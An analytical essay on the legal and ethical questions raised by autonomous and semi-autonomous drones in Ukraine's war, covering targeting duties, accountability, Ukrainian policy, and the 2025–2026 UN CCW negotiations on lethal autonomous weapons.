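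Suppose a Ukrainian pilot locks a drone onto a Russian ammunition truck from 2,000 metres away. Halfway through the flight, which takes about a minute, a woman on a bicycle comes into view next to the truck. The truck is still a lawful target, because a civilian nearby doesn't protect it. But someone now has to weigh the expected harm to her against the military advantage of destroying the truck, and the law gives no formula for this. If the drone could circle and strike after she has passed, the duty to take precautions would probably require that, even if her death wouldn't count as excessive.

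| Duty | Pilot with a working link | Semi-autonomous drone, link lost | Autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguish | Sees that the truck is military and the woman is not | Follows the truck that the pilot identified | Attacks whatever matches its target profile |
| Avoid excessive harm | Weighs the harm again with her in view | Relies on what the pilot saw before the link broke | Relies on what people judged before launch |
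| Take precautions | Turns the drone away or waits | Continues, unless its software can recognise her and break off | Continues, unless its software can recognise her and break off |
| Review the weapon | State checks the warhead and controls | State also checks how well the software holds the right target | State also checks what the software mistakes for a target |

A pilot who loses the link to his drone hasn't necessarily broken the law. That depends on what was feasible and what he could have known. Gunners can't call back a shell either, though it may be in the air for a minute. The pilot therefore has to consider, before he locks on, who might come down the road in the next minute. This matters more for a drone than for a shell, because a shell falls roughly where the gunner aimed it, while a drone locked onto a truck will follow it into a village.

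Legal reviews of weapons are harder when the software keeps changing. Updates to NORDA's terminal guidance, for example, added the ability to chase moving vehicles. For a lawyer, that is close to a new weapon, even if the hardware is the same. The *Rolling text* (2025), a set of draft rules from a UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), asks states to review any change that significantly affects how such a weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets.

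### Verifying a target that nobody has chosen yet

Autonomous weapons raise a harder legal problem. In *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Aurel Sari, a law professor at the University of Exeter, divides the duty to verify targets into four tasks. The attacker must gather information, assess its reliability, determine the object's legal status, and confirm that the thing about to be hit is that object. Even if everyone agrees that rocket launchers are lawful targets, a person or machine must still check that a particular object is a launcher and not a civilian van.

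A pilot who marks a truck can finish all four tasks before the drone operates on its own. If the software picks the truck, the software has to do the last task after launch. Sari's example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area, listens for radar signals and dives on a radar whose signal matches one in its library. People decided in advance that hostile radars are lawful targets and how closely a signal must match, and the weapon then finds the individual radar.

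The ICRC holds that people can't delegate any legal judgment to a machine. The user of an autonomous weapon must therefore be satisfied, when switching it on, that every strike it might carry out would be lawful. This is realistic only if the weapon operates in a small area, for a short time and against a narrow list of targets. A user might be able to make that judgment for ten minutes over an empty stretch of the kill zone, but not for an afternoon over a road that cyclists use.

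Sari objects that nobody can verify a target the weapon hasn't found yet. He argues that the ICRC's position, taken strictly, would make every autonomous weapon illegal, which the ICRC doesn't claim. He would let a machine do part of the checking if its operator can predict how it will check and account for the result afterwards.

This disagreement affects the woman on the bicycle less than one might expect. Sari accepts that current software can't weigh civilian harm against military advantage. He suggests that a weapon could hand that judgment back to a person, make it itself, or break off the attack whenever civilians or their property are at risk. Jamming prevents the weapon from consulting a person in the places where Ukraine most wants autonomy, and software can't yet make the judgment. A weapon that breaks off would be lawful but much less useful near villages. It would also protect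 the woman only if the software recognised her, and Russian troops could learn to avoid attack by parking next to houses.

### Who is responsible if she dies?

Responsibility for an attack lies with people, not the machine. The ICRC points out that a human always decides to launch, even if people talk about weapons "deciding", and under the UN draft, responsibility can't pass to machines. Neither source settles which human is responsible.

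When a pilot has marked the target, the pilot is the obvious person to question. With an autonomous weapon, the crew chose the area, engineers trained the software, and an official approved it for use. Each can truthfully say they never chose to attack this woman. War-crimes courts generally require intent or knowledge, so if the software simply fails, there may be nobody to convict. The state is still responsible for what its armed forces do, but that may mean compensation years later rather than a trial.

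Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that accountability is meaningful only if people have meaningful control over the weapon. Control does make it easier to find the responsible person, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will be held accountable. The New York Times notes that guided bombs and missiles under full human control have often killed innocent people without anyone being held responsible.

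Armies could narrow the gap with little effort. Before each launch, a crew could record the area, the permitted types of target, the time limit and the name of the person who approved them, and store the record separately from the drone.

### The case for stricter limits

Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice chair of Stop Killer Robots, told The New York Times that the capacity to select targets autonomously is "a moral line that should not be crossed". According to *Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant, and should be banned*, the UN Secretary-General has used almost the same words but drew the line at machines targeting humans. A drone that autonomously targets only radars would therefore cross Asaro's line but not the Secretary-General's.

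People usually defend such a line by arguing that killing someone requires a person who recognises what they are doing and can refuse, and that software that matches a shape can do neither. Defenders of autonomy reply that people still choose the area and the kind of target. The journal article *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the duty to distinguish limits when, where and how armies may use these weapons but can't justify banning them outright. That is a good answer to the claim that existing law already forbids them, but it doesn't answer Asaro, since a legal act can still be wrong.

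Anna Nadibaidze asks whether people get "enough time and space" for the judgment that war requires, Al Jazeera reports. Her concern applies to most of the weapons in Ukraine, because a person approves their attacks. An officer who has three seconds to approve a target framed in red is formally in the loop but may not be judging anything, and automation bias makes this worse.

Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, goes further. In UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, he calls the human-in-the-loop framework "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine. This seems too sweeping. Khartiia's staff may watch a suspected hideout for a long time before they send a drone, and Bober compared the picture with a map before Lipa locked on. If human approval were worthless, little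 would be lost by giving it up, and most critics of autonomous weapons presumably don't want to conclude that.

In the same Al Jazeera report, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, raises the more practical difficulty that outsiders often have to take armies at their word about how much humans are involved. Outsiders can't know what a commander was thinking either, but a rule requiring human approval is unusually easy to break unseen, because a strike looks the same whether a person or a machine chose the target. Walsh's point therefore supports limits that outsiders can check more easily, such as a ban on certain targets.

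### The case for more autonomy

Ukraine's most basic argument is that its survival is at stake. In 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov told The New York Times that Ukraine had to field AI-powered drones quickly and in large numbers or risk defeat. Hoskins, despite his doubts about human control, expects any country facing an existential threat to use whatever it has.

Critics answer that the law of war binds the defender as well as the aggressor, and that it exists for these situations. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), Amy McAuliffe, a specialist in weapons technology, worries that battlefield incentives will "completely push aside" human decisions about proportionate force and civilians. The argument from survival is also weaker than it seems, because none of the main proposals would ban terminal guidance, the kind of autonomy that has helped Ukraine most so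 far.

Jamming is a stronger argument because it makes constant control impossible, but the law doesn't require constant control. A pilot can choose the target before the link breaks or steer the drone through a fibre-optic cable. The hard cases are flights that lose the link long before the target comes into view. On those flights, the alternative to software that looks for a fuel tank may be a drone that dives on fixed coordinates, which could easily be more dangerous for people nearby.

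Supporters also argue that machines keep soldiers out of danger. Remote control already provides most of that protection, and autonomy adds to it mainly by reducing the number of operators. Opponents reply that autonomy may move some of the risk from soldiers to civilians, who have no say in this.

Human pilots also make mistakes because they get tired, frightened and angry, and The New York Times observes that "no golden age is being left behind". Russia's diplomats argue similarly at the UN that autonomous weapons can significantly reduce the harm of war. What happened at the gas station in Zaporizhzhia makes Russia a less credible advocate, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. There is little evidence to test it, because nobody has published how often human-flown and software-guided drones in this war hit civilians by mistake. A software flaw can also affect more attacks than one pilot's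 error, because it is present in every drone that runs the same version of the recognition software.

Autonomy is easiest to defend in weapons that attack military equipment where there are no civilians. Weapons that search for people are the hardest to justify, because their software must distinguish soldiers from civilians and recognize when someone is surrendering.

### What are Ukraine's own rules?

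Ukraine's rules on human control are hard to determine. Lucile Brizard of UNITED24 Media wrote in August 2026 that the defence ministry currently bans full autonomy and that a person has to confirm the target "in the final stages of interception". But later in the same article, she wrote that Ukraine has no official policy or framework on deploying autonomous weapons.

Both statements could be true. The ministry may have internal instructions while the state has no published policy, or the rules may have been written mainly for interceptor drones, which would explain the word "interception". Brizard neither names nor quotes the document. In March 2025, CSIS found no formal definition of an autonomous weapon in Ukrainian law or policy, so it would have been unclear which weapons a prohibition covered at that time.

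In practice, the final approval usually comes from people close to the weapon, such as the pilot and navigator in Khartiia or the operator of an armed ground robot. No public rule appears to set a minimum rank for these decisions or require a second person, so Bober's check may be Khartiia's habit rather than army policy.

Officials' statements in 2026 are not fully consistent. Yurii Myronenko gave the standard description, in which AI recommends and the operator decides. But Andrii Hrytseniuk seemed to confirm that some turrets fire on drones by themselves, and Fedorov disclosed the test strikes in Crimea by a drone that chooses its own targets. If the ministry's ban already applied at the time of those strikes, either it exempts tests or somebody ignored it.

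### The draft rules at the UN

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

The December 2025 draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) covers weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator stepping in. It would ban those that are indiscriminate by nature, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects the user can't anticipate and limit. Armies could use the others with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Sari notes that delegates have repeatedly criticised this phrase as vague.

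The draft is more specific about how to achieve that control. Under it, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without a human, and take measures against automation bias. The draft uses "should" rather than "must" for nearly all of these measures.

In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text. In early September, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged governments to adopt it as it stood or in a stronger form.

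They adopted a weaker one. On the last day, American and Russian diplomats pushed through extensive deletions, according to a Washington Post report that Xinhua's Tan (2026) summarised in *US and Russia reported to have weakened safety clauses in UN talks on AI weapons*. The deleted passages required such weapons to work predictably and reliably, users to consider ethics, and humans to review military targets identified by AI before a strike. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, with the UN's cameras off and no civil-society observers in the room. Smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the changes. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) also singles out the loss of human review, but it relies on the same Post report.

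Tan notes that the Pentagon's own 2023 directive contains provisions similar to several that the United States was removing. The president ordered an update to the directive in June, but it still hadn't appeared in late September.

The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September, and Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) puts the number of countries at 128. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, called it "a monumental result". According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said the final version still includes a definition, a requirement for control and human judgment, and measures on accountability. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch nevertheless judged the text a sufficient basis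 for negotiating a treaty in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

### Who wants a treaty?

Halfway through the CCW's review conference in November, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, well above the August count, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Brazil, Ireland and Norway led the push for negotiations, according to Lex International, a Geneva group quoted by Geo News. In September 2025, France and Germany were among 42 states that declared the draft ready to negotiate, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*.

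Lex International, which funds policy work and favours new rules, named the United States, Russia, India and Israel as key opponents of such rules. Russia's own statement in September supports the claim about Russia. Its delegate saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions and said that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. Nadibaidze complains about a similar situation, in which each military defines the human's role for itself. Türkiye, which makes the Kargu-2, joined the September consensus but opposes a binding treaty. China and Britain both welcomed the report and asked for a new mandate that everyone could accept, but neither called for a treaty in its statement.

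Ukraine appears not to have said publicly whether it wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. In an October 2025 statement on conventional weapons, the Delegation of Ukraine (2025) supported the CCW and condemned Russia's use of cluster munitions, but didn't mention autonomous weapons. Either position would be awkward for Ukraine, because it has European backers that want rules, an American backer that doesn't, and its own weapons programme.

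The review conference ended early on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank:

1. On Monday, Russia blocked the agenda.
2. Earlier in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028.
3. By Thursday evening, every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, the UN's sign for disputed text.
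4. At about 2:00 on Saturday, the text proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. It no longer promised that the instrument would be binding.
5. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

Løvold writes for a Lex International newsletter, and some of his details come from delegates in the hallways. He attributes the final objections to Russia, whose head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions to agree to any negotiations. He says in more general terms that the United States gradually weakened the text. Talks will continue, but either country can veto binding rules in the CCW, so Løvold expects states that want a treaty to pursue it elsewhere. Russia couldn't block such a treaty, but it wouldn't be bound by it.

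### What would the proposed rules change in Ukraine?

The proposed rules would change little about the weapons Ukraine uses most. The table applies the December 2025 draft, which was stronger than the September text, and the August proposals of the ICRC (2026). The ICRC proposals would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and never people.

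| System | December 2025 draft | ICRC's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled armed robot | Leaves alone | Leave alone |
| Drone locked onto a marked target | Leaves alone | Leave alone |
| Avengers' highlights in video | Leaves alone | Leave alone |
| Swarmer's bombers, with marked targets | Probably leaves alone | Probably leave alone |
| Turret that fires at drones by itself | Restricts | Restrict |
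| Russia's V2U | Restricts, or bans if users can't anticipate its effects | Ban against people, restrict against equipment |
| AI-equipped Molniya sent to a gas station | Restricts, or bans if users can't anticipate its effects | Ban, because a gas station isn't military by nature |
| Ukraine's 2024 test drones, as their maker describes them | Restricts, or bans if users can't anticipate their effects | Ban, because they attacked people |

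Existing law already forbids an attack on a gas station that serves only civilians, whoever or whatever picks the aim point.

The two columns differ mainly on weapons that target people. Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, called the lack of a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons a shortcoming and didn't expect states to fix it soon. To protect civilians, the draft recommends restricting autonomous weapons to "military objects". This falls well short of a ban on targeting soldiers, though the wording could be read as excluding them.

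The draft also wouldn't require a live link to an operator. It calls for a way to deactivate the weapon "and/or" a mechanism such as self-destruction, so a drone that nobody can call back could comply if it blew itself up after a set time.

Drones that can work in either mode are the hardest to classify. In *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), the United States classified such a weapon by how its operator uses it in a particular attack. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said in September 2026 that the new definition instead depends on what a system "is capable of doing", whatever its designers intended. He considered a weapon autonomous only if it chooses targets within a class, not if people have already identified a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation.

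If an update let a Bumblebee pick targets, it would therefore have the relevant capability on every flight. An attack on a building that Lipa had chosen would probably still fall outside the rules, but Ukraine would need a record of who marked the target to show this.
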